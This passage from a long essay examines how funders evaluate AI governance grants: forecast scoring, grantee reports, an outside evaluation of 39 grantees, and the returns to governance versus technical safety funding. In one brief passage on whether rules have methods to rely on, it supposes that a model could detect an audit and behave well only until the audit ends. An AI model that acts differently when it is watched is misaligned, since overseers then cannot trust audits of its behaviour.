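Secrecy makes such suspicions harder to answer. Transformer found that Public First's super PACs had received at least $5.5 million from donors the group did not name, while Leading the Future's main PAC named all of its donors. Groups that want AI companies to be more open could weaken the charge of hidden coordination by naming their own donors.

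### Why organizations' reports leave out harms

On the day of the veto, the sponsors of SB 1047 (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) issued a press release titled *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). In its subtitle, they said the bill "brought AI safety to forefront of a national movement for action". That may well be true, but the same attention also helped mobilize the bill's opponents.

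Organizations may leave out harms to please donors, but also because staff who spent a year on a bill usually believe in it. Harms are also harder to notice than successes such as a new law, which has a date and a text. A backlash may appear years later, as a donation to an opponent or a meeting that an official declines. The harm may also fall on another organization, whose staff have no reason to connect it with someone else's campaign.

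Before a campaign starts, a funder could ask each grantee to write down how the campaign might do harm and what the first signs would be. After the campaign, an outside evaluator could interview opponents about what made them act. The funder should also attribute the same share of a policy's good and bad effects to an organization. For example, an organization that claims 20% of the credit for a law should accept 20% of the responsibility for the law's side effects.

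Leaving out harms can greatly change an estimate. If a funder made many grants like Open Philanthropy's second example and its grantees reported successes and failures but not harms, the reported average would be 40 units per grant, twice the true figure.

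## How funders evaluate governance grants

Funders can evaluate a governance grant by forecasting its results, reading the grantee's reports, deciding whether to renew it, and reviewing what it achieved, though outsiders see only part of this process.

| Stage | What funders usually publish | What they usually keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | The recipient, the amount and a short argument | The full write-up, staff doubts and any forecasts |
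| During the grant | Occasional summaries covering many grantees | Each grantee's own reports |
| At renewal | The new amount, sometimes with praise for past work | Scored forecasts and reasons for ending support |
| Afterwards | An occasional review, often without naming weak projects | Judgments of individual grants |

### Betting on a few large successes

Many funders in this field practice hits-based giving, so they expect many grants to fail. *Our grantmaking process*, which describes how one AI risk fund works, gives the example of a niche policy proposal that might influence national policy or be ignored completely by governments. The fund compares itself to a venture capital firm that invests in many startups and hopes to profit from a few. According to Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks also looks for hits, often through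 policy advocacy.

A governance funder may have too few clear results to judge its own skill, whereas a venture capital firm eventually learns which startups made money. Suppose each of a good funder's grants has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding, compared with 1 in 100 for a poor funder's. After 20 grants, the good funder has a 36% chance of having no successes, and the poor one has an 82% chance. A record of no successes would therefore multiply the odds that the funder is the poor one by only about 2.3.

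In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organization has usually tried to equalize marginal returns, so that the next dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. He now wants staff to pay more attention to ambitious goals. Many of the best grants were possible only because staff had first recruited a founder or helped create an organization. Those grants were far above the funder's usual threshold, but the preparation took time that staff could have spent comparing ordinary grants.

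An example with invented figures shows why trying to start a new organization might be worthwhile. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of good per $1 million. In six months, a grantmaker could approve $12 million in ordinary grants that produce 11 units per million, which is 12 units more than the same money would produce at the threshold. The grantmaker could instead try to start an organization that would spend $5 million and produce 40 units per million. If the attempt had a 20% chance of success, the expected gain over the threshold would be 30 units (0.2 × 5 × 30).

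Berger supports his case with early grants that succeeded. One was a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, which grew from five fellows to several cohorts a year of about 100 scholars. To judge the strategy, a donor would also need to know how many similar projects received money and failed.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that donors give organizations bad incentives when they consider only what the next dollar will fund. Of two think tanks that do identical work, one might pay for its best research first and ask donors to fund its newsletter, while the other pays for the newsletter first and warns that its best research will end without donations. A donor who considers only the next dollar will prefer the second.

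### Forecasts and arguments before the grant

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. According to Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their internal write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. They later mark each prediction true or false, usually when they consider a renewal.

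By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. Staff had marked 743 of these true or false and 115 "not assessed". The other 487 were overdue for scoring.

Open Philanthropy's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A 70% forecast, for example, scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's average was only somewhat better than the 0.25 someone would score by always saying 50%.

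Staff were mostly well calibrated, meaning events they considered 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. They were much worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones, perhaps because they usually spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast.

The main exception was the staff's most confident predictions. Only slightly more than half of those above 90% came true. Staff had scored just eight of these, but if each event had really been 95% likely, the chance of three or more not happening would have been under 1%, so the overconfidence was probably real. Staff who want a grant approved also have a reason to sound certain.

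These forecasts have other limits as evidence about policy work. Only 13% of them looked at least four years ahead, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. One of Prieto's examples is an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, an outcome that partly depends on the forecaster.

The largest gap concerns counterfactual impact. Muehlhauser acknowledged in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016) that grant decisions also depend on judgments about what would happen without the grant. If staff give a bill a 60% chance of passing with a grant and 50% without it, then once they make the grant, they can score only the first estimate.

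Founders Pledge publishes its arguments instead. Its case for Horizon has five steps.

| Step | Evidence that Founders Pledge offers | What a donor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Government lacks technical expertise | Few new AI PhDs enter government, and politicians of both parties complain about the shortage | Which decisions suffer because of it |
| Government cannot fix this alone | Hiring is slow and pay is lower than in companies | Whether hiring reform would be cheaper |
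| Horizon can place experts | More than 50 placements, and interviews with fellows and people around them | Who would otherwise have held the posts |
| Fellows stay | Everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service | How many would have entered anyway |
| More money would help | Horizon could expand its fellowship, workshops and career advice | The cost of each additional fellow |

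Founders Pledge called Horizon "one of the best bets" for supporting new talent in the field. Outsiders can examine each step of its argument, which they cannot do with an internal write-up, but it includes no probabilities that anyone could score later. A forecast of how many fellows would stay would have been useful, since Horizon's more recent figure is over 90%, compared with 100% earlier, though the two may use different definitions.

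The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders to judge how much good different amounts of money would do at each applicant. Software then combines their judgments, giving more weight to the recommenders the donors trust most. Mowshowitz has been a recommender three times. In 2024 and 2025 he worked well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

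In 2025, one recommender gave low priority to training programs, partly because he expected other people to favor them. A rejection may therefore reflect the recommenders' priorities more than the applicant's merits. Using several recommenders reduces the effect of one person's mistakes, but it doesn't help if they all rely on the same reputations.

### A decision in 12 days

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes shorter grant investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the project. That grant was not for governance, but the faster procedure isn't limited to technical research.

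In 12 days, a grantmaker can read a plan, check a budget and call people who know the founder. The grantmaker has much less time to interview the officials a policy group hopes to influence, find out how opponents would react, or ask outside experts whether the policy would do good, so the decision depends more on the founder's reputation. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, but few founders of policy groups have such clear public evidence of their ability.

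Coefficient Giving wants to make grants faster mainly because it thinks AI could transform society within a few years. It also expects many new donors, and organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use more money well. Staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking, so shorter investigations let each person handle more grants.

A funder's speed matters more when the work has to be finished sooner. If a think tank's work will be useful for only the next 36 months, a three-month grant investigation uses up 8% of that time. The investigation is worthwhile if it raises the expected value of each remaining month by more than about 9%. If the work will be useful for only 12 months, the same investigation uses up a quarter of the time and must raise the expected value of each remaining month by more than a third.

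This calculation leaves out the risk of a backlash. As a compromise, funders could approve a small first grant quickly and investigate more thoroughly before making a larger one.

### Reports and renewals

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations to support civil society groups that work on AI. Grantees send it narrative and financial reports, and the fund publishes summaries. In one summary, the fund (then called the European AI Fund) sorted grantees' reports by its own evaluation criteria. Grantees said they had gained expertise but had trouble recruiting specialists and deciding exactly what to ask policymakers for. The difficulties they reported are fairly credible, because grantees have little reason to invent them.

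The European AI & Society Fund says in its *Impact report* that its money significantly increased the capacity of all its grantees. The report draws on grantees' reports from April 2023, and grantees who hope for another grant have an incentive to say this.

The fund also wants to strengthen the whole field. The European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024* lists 45 supported organizations in 19 countries, while its annual report for 2025 lists 60 in 27 countries and describes growth in the community's "collective power". These numbers show that the fund's reach expanded. To find out whether the field also became stronger, an evaluator could ask European officials each year which civil society groups they had consulted about AI and whether the advice was useful.

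When a grant comes up for renewal, the funder can compare these reports with its original expectations. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double the previous four years' support. The announcement describes how Epoch will expand but not how its earlier work compared with the funder's forecasts. For outsiders, a renewal is weak evidence that earlier work succeeded, because the funder may simply like the organization's new plan. Likewise, a grant may end because the funder's strategy changed.

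### Open Philanthropy's review of a grant competition

In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 toward a Future of Life Institute competition that funded 37 projects on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results about 18 months into the projects. Staff asked whether they had influenced which projects were selected, whether the competition had helped the field, which projects the grant had made possible, and what they had learned.

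About eight projects were below the funding cutoff before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, but the institute might have supported some of them anyway by making other grants smaller. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight went fairly well and two made less progress than expected.

Open Philanthropy also tried to trace its influence on the selection. Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers, argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four won grants. Staff thought those four would probably have failed in the first round without him.

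They judged the six policy and strategy projects less favorably. They thought at least some of these would have happened anyway, and that Open Philanthropy would probably not have wanted to fund them directly. They had looked at the projects only briefly and had low confidence in this judgment. They also thought their money probably had little effect on the field, since the competition would have gone ahead without it. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought the money was well spent but was less sure that his own time had been.

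Few funders publish such modest conclusions about their own grants. But one of the two main reviewers, Daniel Dewey, had helped the institute run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy also left most projects unnamed to protect their reputations, so outsiders cannot check its assessment of the policy projects.

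### An outside evaluation of 39 grantees

*Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) seems to be the most thorough outside evaluation of AI governance grants. It covers the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which gave about $23 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. The money came from Luminate, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and the Knight and Hewlett foundations. About 62% went to the two centers, at Harvard and MIT, that led the initiative. Many grantees worked on misinformation, privacy or criminal justice, so the results may not apply to research on frontier developers.

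The Miami Foundation, which managed the initiative's money, hired the consultancy Caribou Digital in August 2021 to evaluate the grants. The evaluators read more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and held 30 interviews. They had to reconstruct the initiative's theory of change, which was only implied in its documents. They then looked at how widely people used the grantees' work, whether it informed governments and companies, whether policy or practice changed, and whether a community of specialists had formed.

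| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What did grantees produce? | More than 250 publications, and 21 AI products that they built or improved |
| Did other researchers cite the work? | In a random sample of 45 academic publications, 31% had five or fewer citations and 33% had at least 100 |
| Did it inform governments or companies? | 14 of the 39 grantees gave examples |
| Did policy or practice change? | 10 grantees linked specific changes to their work |
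| Did any grantees report only outputs? | Seven did, and they had received 6% of the money |
| Did a community form? | More people and institutions took part, but interviewees disagreed about how united they were |

Etulain and colleagues did not estimate what would have happened without the grants, so the ten grantees who linked changes to their work do not establish a success rate of 26%. The evidence also varied in strength. Amazon added bias tests to one of its products and published an article crediting Oxford researchers. Mozilla said its fellows had contributed to Twitter's ban on political advertising, but admitted that direct attribution was difficult.

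The interviews that Etulain and colleagues cite for policy changes were with people at organizations that had received grants, not with the officials who made the decisions. The evaluators sometimes confirmed a change from public documents, but these rarely show why it happened. The evaluators acknowledged that most examples of grantees informing policy were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured". The evaluation may also miss some influence, because confidentiality agreements prevented grantees from describing what companies had changed.

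The evaluation contains inconsistencies. The summary places all the government policy changes at the local level in the United States, but a later section includes a Canadian rule on automated decisions. The evaluators also count eight local bans on face surveillance in Massachusetts, while the grantee they quote claims seven.

Etulain and colleagues left it to the funders to decide whether the initiative had achieved enough. They recommended funding a wider range of grantees, because academic institutions had received 80% of the money and only 15% of grantees were outside the United States. They also advised future funders to define the community's mission and to plan and pay for impact measurement from the start.

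### Incentives to judge generously

Funders judge their own grant choices using evidence written mostly by grantees. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a forecast usually scored it, because they were the grantee's main contact. Prieto warned that staff might unconsciously choose easy predictions or score ambiguous ones in their own favor. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also encourage strong grantees to propose larger plans, so the grantmakers may later have to evaluate ideas they helped shape.

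*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes close relationships between the field and its major donors. It also notes that feedback on strategy is limited because some of the dangers may appear only in the future.

Funders that raise money from other donors have a further reason to sound confident. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) says the fund believes a series of US-China discussions on AI and biosecurity remains "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international conversations on those risks. This may be true, but the fund chose the grant and also asks donors for money.

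Outside checks on funders can also be limited. Giving What We Can, an advisory organization, writes in *Founders Pledge* that it once recommended the same fund because Founders Pledge managed it. It later removed the fund when it decided to rely only on evaluators it had investigated. The removal was not a finding against the fund, but the earlier recommendation had added little independent evidence about the fund's grants.

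People who review organizations may also keep negative opinions to themselves. Mowshowitz silently leaves out organizations that he considers a poor use of the next dollar, or that his full opinion would probably hurt, and he removes any that ask him to. This protects small organizations from public criticism, but readers cannot tell whether an organization is missing because he disliked it or because he never looked at it.

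He also argues that repeated applications distort good work, because people choose projects that funders will find easy to judge. He favors unconditional grants to trusted people and rewards for past achievements. Rewards would reduce the need for forecasts, but someone would still have to decide who caused each achievement.

### Workable improvements

Funders could ask someone other than the grantmaker to score forecasts, and make those forecasts more specific to policy. For example, Founders Pledge gave Apart Research $200,000 in early 2026 to help develop ways to measure AI manipulation for the European AI Office before its enforcement powers began in August. A useful forecast would be the probability that the Office uses those methods in an official assessment by the end of 2027.

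Funders could also forecast what applicants will do if rejected. If staff reject 20 proposals and predict that each has a 30% chance of going ahead anyway, about six should. If 14 do, the staff have been underestimating how replaceable their money is. Funders can test such estimates mainly on rejected proposals.

Outsiders should interview officials, and choose them without relying on the grantee's suggestions. They could first ask everyone who worked on a rule which research they had used, and mention the grantee only afterwards, which would make polite praise less likely. Setting aside 1% of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's grants would have provided about $230,000 for this work.

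Publishing failures would help other donors avoid repeating them. A funder worried about grantees' reputations could publish all its forecasts and scores for a group of grants without naming the grantees, and state how many forecasts are still unscored. GiveWell, for example, made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and reviewed the 198 with known results. Funders could also publish named case studies of their own mistakes, such as a poor choice of strategy, without blaming the grantee.

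Comparing grantees with rejected applicants would provide better evidence of what grants achieve, but successful applicants were probably stronger to begin with. A funder with 20 similar applicants and money for ten could avoid this bias by choosing grantees by lottery. Even then, if eight of the ten grantees and three of the ten rejected applicants influenced a policy, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Several funders would probably have to combine their results, and they would need to record which rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

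## Returns to governance and technical safety funding compared

Whether a donor would do more good by funding governance work or technical safety research depends on marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar already spent. Nobody has measured this for either field. Published estimates for technical research differ by factors of thousands, and there seem to be no such estimates for governance.

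### The next dollar and the average dollar

Suppose, with invented figures, that governance organizations have spent $100 million and technical researchers $200 million, and that each group has produced 1,000 units of good. Governance has averaged 10 units per $1 million and technical research 5. But if donors have already funded the best governance projects, the next $1 million might produce 2 units in governance and 4 in technical research. A donor should then choose technical research, even though governance has the higher average.

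Some past successes, such as helping to found CSET in 2019, also cannot be repeated. A donor in 2026 can only fund what CSET or a newer center would do with additional money.

The gap between the average and marginal value of a dollar can widen quickly as a field grows. People often assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. Coefficient Giving increased its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Under logarithmic returns, if those grants were the whole field and nothing else had changed, the next dollar in 2025 would have done 29% as much good as the next dollar in 2024.

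Coefficient Giving's staff concluded in early 2025 that more capable AI models had made safety experiments more practical. They thought the main obstacles were now shortages of money and talent, whereas researchers had previously lacked promising directions. If they were right, an additional dollar may have become more valuable even as spending tripled.

Such judgments are uncertain. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), the donor Michael Dickens compared work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) with work to help animals in the long term. He was only 65% confident that returns to existential risk work fell slowly enough for it to remain the better choice at current funding levels.

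### What donors spend on each

Coefficient Giving also publishes a broader total, which covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). This total was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August. The largest grant, $160 million, went to a new technical research organization called Resolution.

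Coefficient Giving gives no separate figure for governance. Subtracting technical safety from the 2025 total leaves $194 million for security and fieldbuilding, but some of that money trains people for governance careers, and grants for policy research may not be in the total. Searching its public list of grants for the word "policy" doesn't give a reliable figure either, because it misses GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, each of which received more than $1 million in 2025.

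Two other funding lists also don't separate governance from technical work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what each major funder will give in 2026, and its figures add up to roughly $1.8 billion. Many of these figures are guesses. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, for example, comes from doubling its giving in the first half of the year. The total may also count some money twice. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculates that about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI.

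*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of 323 events in the field's history, provides the best available comparison. It records $18.4 million in governance grants and $24.6 million in technical safety grants in 2023, so governance received about 43% of the combined total. This is not governance's share of all funding in the field, because the database includes only grants that its compiler could list individually and puts training programs and some large government programs in a separate fieldbuilding category. The figures are also three years old.

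The same database shows governance funding growing 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. That growth figure depends heavily on the starting year, because in 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to CSET, about three times the amount recorded for all governance grants in 2023.

Older totals are mainly useful for measuring growth. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that spending on AI risk in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to spend about 25 times the 2019 estimate in a single year.

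Philanthropy also provides only part of the funding. In a 2025 review of neglected work on AI for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens points out that AI companies invest a significant amount in safety research, while most of their policy spending opposes safety rules. Counting company money would make technical research look much less neglected, but it would not settle the comparison, since companies may avoid the research most inconvenient for them.

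### Whether companies would use safety methods anyway

The main argument for funding governance first is that a safety method protects nobody until developers use it. A company that delays a release to run a better test may lose customers to a competitor that skips the test. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards suggests that this pressure affects even a company that takes the risks seriously.

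Still, companies have adopted some methods without any law requiring them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces the method to safety research published in 2016 and 2017. It counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method was standard practice. Developers wanted it because it made their products more useful. Governance therefore probably matters most for methods that take a company's time or money without improving its products, such as a long outside test before release.

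Rules could also help technical researchers by giving them more time. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* argues that making a superintelligent system safe takes many trained experts and enough years, and that the years matter more because extra people cannot speed up every step. The essay calls its estimate very rough. To use an invented example, suppose progress equals the number of years multiplied by the square root of the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers would then raise progress by only 41%, while doubling the years would double it. A law that turned five years into six would help as much as hiring 44% more researchers.

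This argument shows that extra time would be valuable, but a donor also needs to know how likely a grant is to provide any. Dickens accepts that slower development would delay medical advances, but he thinks the risk of extinction easily outweighs a delay of even a few decades. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely, or who gives little weight to future generations, would disagree.

### Whether rules have methods to rely on

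Supporters of technical research reply that a law can require a good test only if somebody has invented one. An audit requirement would achieve little if a model could detect the audit and behave well until it was over. In that case, more governance funding might produce rules that companies can satisfy without making their models safer.

Supporters of technical safety research also argue that it is less likely to backfire. A failed experiment usually wastes only its budget, whereas a failed bill can mobilize opponents, as SB 1047 may have done in California.

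Both points are weaker than they appear. Some useful rules, such as the incident reporting and whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, need no new science. Technical work can also do harm. In a comment on *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, a reader asks whether much safety research merely makes AI products easier to sell. The author replies that some people's work probably does more harm than good, but that everyone disagrees about whose work that is.

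*A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending in 2017 at $43.2 million, but $30 million of this went to OpenAI, which later intensified the AI race. That grant makes it harder to assume that technical safety funding is harmless.

Dickens thinks neither approach is likely to prevent an AI catastrophe, but he is more optimistic about policy. He thinks researchers understand enough to know that they are nowhere near making advanced AI reliably safe, while it is less clear what good regulation would take. He notes that regulation is popular with the public and that SB 1047 failed only because of a veto. That is some evidence that a similar bill could pass, though opponents also learn from bills that nearly pass. Dickens says he has no background in policy, and he wrote the review in three months.

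### Research or advocacy

Some donors accept the argument for governance but think too much of the money goes to research. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that governance researchers outnumbered governance advocates three to one. He left out government employees and people working on technical safety.

Green-Lowe's count is a real measurement, though it depends on how he classified people whose jobs involve both research and advocacy. It doesn't show that the next advocate would achieve more than the next researcher, since each advocate might need the work of three researchers, or one researcher might be able to supply ten advocates. His position also gave him a reason to think advocacy deserved more money.

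Dickens reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that research is most useful over 10 or 20 years, as experts slowly agree on what to do, and that advanced AI will probably arrive sooner. Governments already have some idea of how to regulate AI, so he would rather pay people to write bills and talk to officials than fund more research, and his two main recommendations on AI risk are for this kind of work.

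In the summary that opens Dickens's review, Rethink Priorities writes that "quick estimates" put money for implementing safety ideas at less than 10% of the money for research. Dickens writes that he has made no serious attempt to estimate the amounts. The 10% figure is therefore a rough impression, and it is probably out of date, since Public First alone spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections.

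The strongest objection to advocacy is the risk of a backlash. Dickens reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support, from which he infers that milder kinds of advocacy are unlikely to backfire. He admits that he has no direct evidence for this inference, and it is doubtful because a protest and a campaign against a particular member of Congress can provoke different people. Dickens does believe that much past advocacy backfired by persuading people that AI was important, which encouraged them to build it. He thinks advocates can avoid this by emphasizing AI's danger instead of its power.

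Defenders of research add that it produces credible experts as well as reports. A researcher who spends three years on compute thresholds may later advise a ministry, and officials may listen because of the earlier work. Cutting research to pay for advocacy could leave advocates with fewer such experts to bring to meetings.

American tax law also affects the comparison. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which can do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to groups that can lobby without limit. Under the rules in force since January 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor about $659,000. A lobbying group given $659,000 instead would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Foundations face different limits, so individual donors may have opportunities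 that large funders lack.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI politics, has estimated that gifts to politicians and political action committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. This expert opinion might be right, but donors cannot check it without seeing how he reached it.

### When each depends on the other

Some of the disagreement disappears if technical and governance work multiply each other's value. Suppose a safety measure helps only if researchers develop it and a law then makes companies use it. If, to use invented figures, researchers have a 40% chance of success and the law has a 10% chance of passing, the measure has a 4% chance of helping (0.4 × 0.1). Raising the researchers' chance by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to that 4%, while raising the law's chance by one point adds 0.4. If both improvements cost the same, the donor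 gets more from funding governance work.

The advice reverses if the law is already likely and the method is not. Complementarity is a reason to look for whichever of the two is less likely, not to split money equally, so donors still have to estimate both probabilities and the cost of raising each.

The two kinds of work can also be substitutes. If governments slowed the race between companies, developers would have more time to find safety methods. If researchers found a cheap and reliable method, companies would need less pressure to adopt it. In either case, success in one field would reduce the value of an additional dollar spent on the other.

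Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of change for AI and spreads its money across approaches that seem useful in many possible futures. This is sensible for a funder large enough to support both researchers and advocates. A small donor doesn't need a balanced portfolio, because balance matters across the field as a whole. They can give everything to the area that large funders are neglecting, if they can identify it.

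Many organizations do both technical safety and governance work. METR tests models, which is technical research, but it also proposed safety policies that companies later adopted. A donor can more easily compare METR with a specific think tank than compare the two fields as a whole.

### Attempts to put numbers on the returns

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a survey of people in the field. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees to choose, from 14 areas, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 people who answered and agreed to publication, 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, efforts to influence companies, and relations between China and the United States.

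The question was about additional resources, so the answers were marginal judgments, but they were the opinions of a small group that the organizers had invited. People at an academic machine learning conference, for example, might well have ranked the areas differently. Many of the invited attendees also thought that the field lacked talented people more than money. If they were right, additional funding may do little in either area until organizations can find good people to hire.

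Another problem with surveys that ask people to trade one kind of grant against another is that two respondents who compare "an exceptional technical researcher" with a policy specialist may be imagining very different people. In a comment under *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a reader said that researchers he would describe in the same words could differ in impact by a factor of more than 10,000.

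Several writers have modeled what one career in AI safety achieves. *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* measures careers in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. Its simplest model assumes that expanding the workforce from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. Dividing that by the 9,650 added people gives about 10 microdooms per person.

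A second model in the same essay assumes logarithmic returns and a 20-point reduction once 100,000 people work in the field. It credits the next career with 49 microdooms:

Risk averted by one more person ≈ 0.2 ÷ (current workforce × ln 100,000)

With a workforce of 350, this comes to about 49.6 in a million. But *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* puts the current workforce at around 2,000, which reduces the result to 8.7 in a million even if views about the danger stay the same.

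The essay's third model assumes that the 350 existing workers have together reduced the risk by 10 percentage points, with most of the impact coming from a few people. Under this assumption, the median worker averts 31 microdooms and the average worker 286. These figures describe the value of people already in the field, so they don't measure what another worker would add.

*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* calculates how much human life a year of one person's work saves. Its low estimate is about 40 years, assuming a field of 10,000 researchers has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% over 20 years. Its median estimate is about a million years, assuming 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5% over five years. The author spent a couple of hours on the calculation and gives no figures for governance or advocacy.

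A more detailed set of models, built for the Center for AI Safety, covers programs for students and professionals, including some run by other organizations. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", which weight a year of work by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. It counts only benefits to technical research, so a student who went into policy would add nothing to the measured benefit.

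A companion model for professionals shows how much such results depend on their assumptions. It estimates that paying a talented scientist $500,000 for a year produces 170 quality-adjusted research years per $1 million, while a $5,200 social event at a major conference produces 29,000 per $1 million. The event is 170 times better because it costs only about $15 per guest and the model assumes that each guest's research shifts very slightly for many years. That shift is a guess, although the costs can be measured. The event's figure was 394,000 before the modelers allowed for people leaving the field and for the lower value of later research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that it mostly uses assumptions made after "a short moment of thought".

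An estimate can also rest on a wrong input. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group later pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, about 33 times as high. Hazem now endorses the model only as an example of what skeptical assumptions imply.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarizes a paper in which Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates that the United States should spend between 1% and 8% of its national income on AI safety each year. The summary converts this to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion, but if 1% is $290 billion, 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. Even if the total were correct, a donor could not use it to decide how to divide money between laboratories and think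 tanks.

Better data would be of limited help because estimates in this field go out of date. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* notes that an organization that works with one political party may become much less effective after an election, and that a line of technical research can go out of fashion within a few years. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on health studies that took eight years to complete.

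### A break-even example

An invented example shows how precise a donor's estimates would have to be. Suppose $10 million of technical research reduces the risk of a catastrophe by one in a million. The same sum for governance adds a probability p of securing a law that reduces the risk by one in a thousand. It also adds a probability q of a backfire that increases the risk by one in two thousand. The expected reduction in risk from the governance grant is:

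p × 0.001 − q × 0.0005

The two grants are equally good if this comes to 0.000001, which happens when:

p = 0.001 + 0.5 × q

If nothing can backfire, governance is the better choice whenever p is above 0.1%. If q is 0.2%, p has to be above 0.2%. Small differences in p and q can reverse the decision. Governance is two and a half times as good as technical research when p is 0.3% and q is 0.1%, but if those values are swapped, the governance grant makes a catastrophe more likely.

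The threshold also depends on the estimate for technical research. Suppose $10 million pays for one 20-year career at $500,000 a year, the cost that the Center for AI Safety's model assumes. The table shows what the published estimates would then imply, ignoring backfires.

| Estimate of technical research | Risk averted by $10 million | Chance of a law needed for governance to match it |
|---|---|---|
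| Low estimate in *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* | 0.01 in a million | 0.001% |
| The invented example | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Linear model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* | 10 in a million | 1% |
| Median in *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* | 40 in a million | 4% |
| Logarithmic model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* | 49 in a million | 4.9% |

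A donor who accepts the top row should fund almost any governance project with a realistic chance of success, while one who accepts the bottom row should require nearly a 1 in 20 chance of a major law for every $10 million. The two rows differ by a factor of almost 5,000, and neither source gives an outsider a way to choose between them.

Past grants cannot establish the value of p. Suppose a funder made 100 governance grants of $10 million each, $1 billion in total, and none secured a law. This would happen about 90% of the time if p were 0.1% and 82% of the time if it were 0.2%, so the result would favor the lower value by a factor of only 1.1. Exactly one success would favor the higher value by a factor of 1.8. The funder would need roughly 10,000 grants, costing $100 billion, to distinguish the two values reliably.

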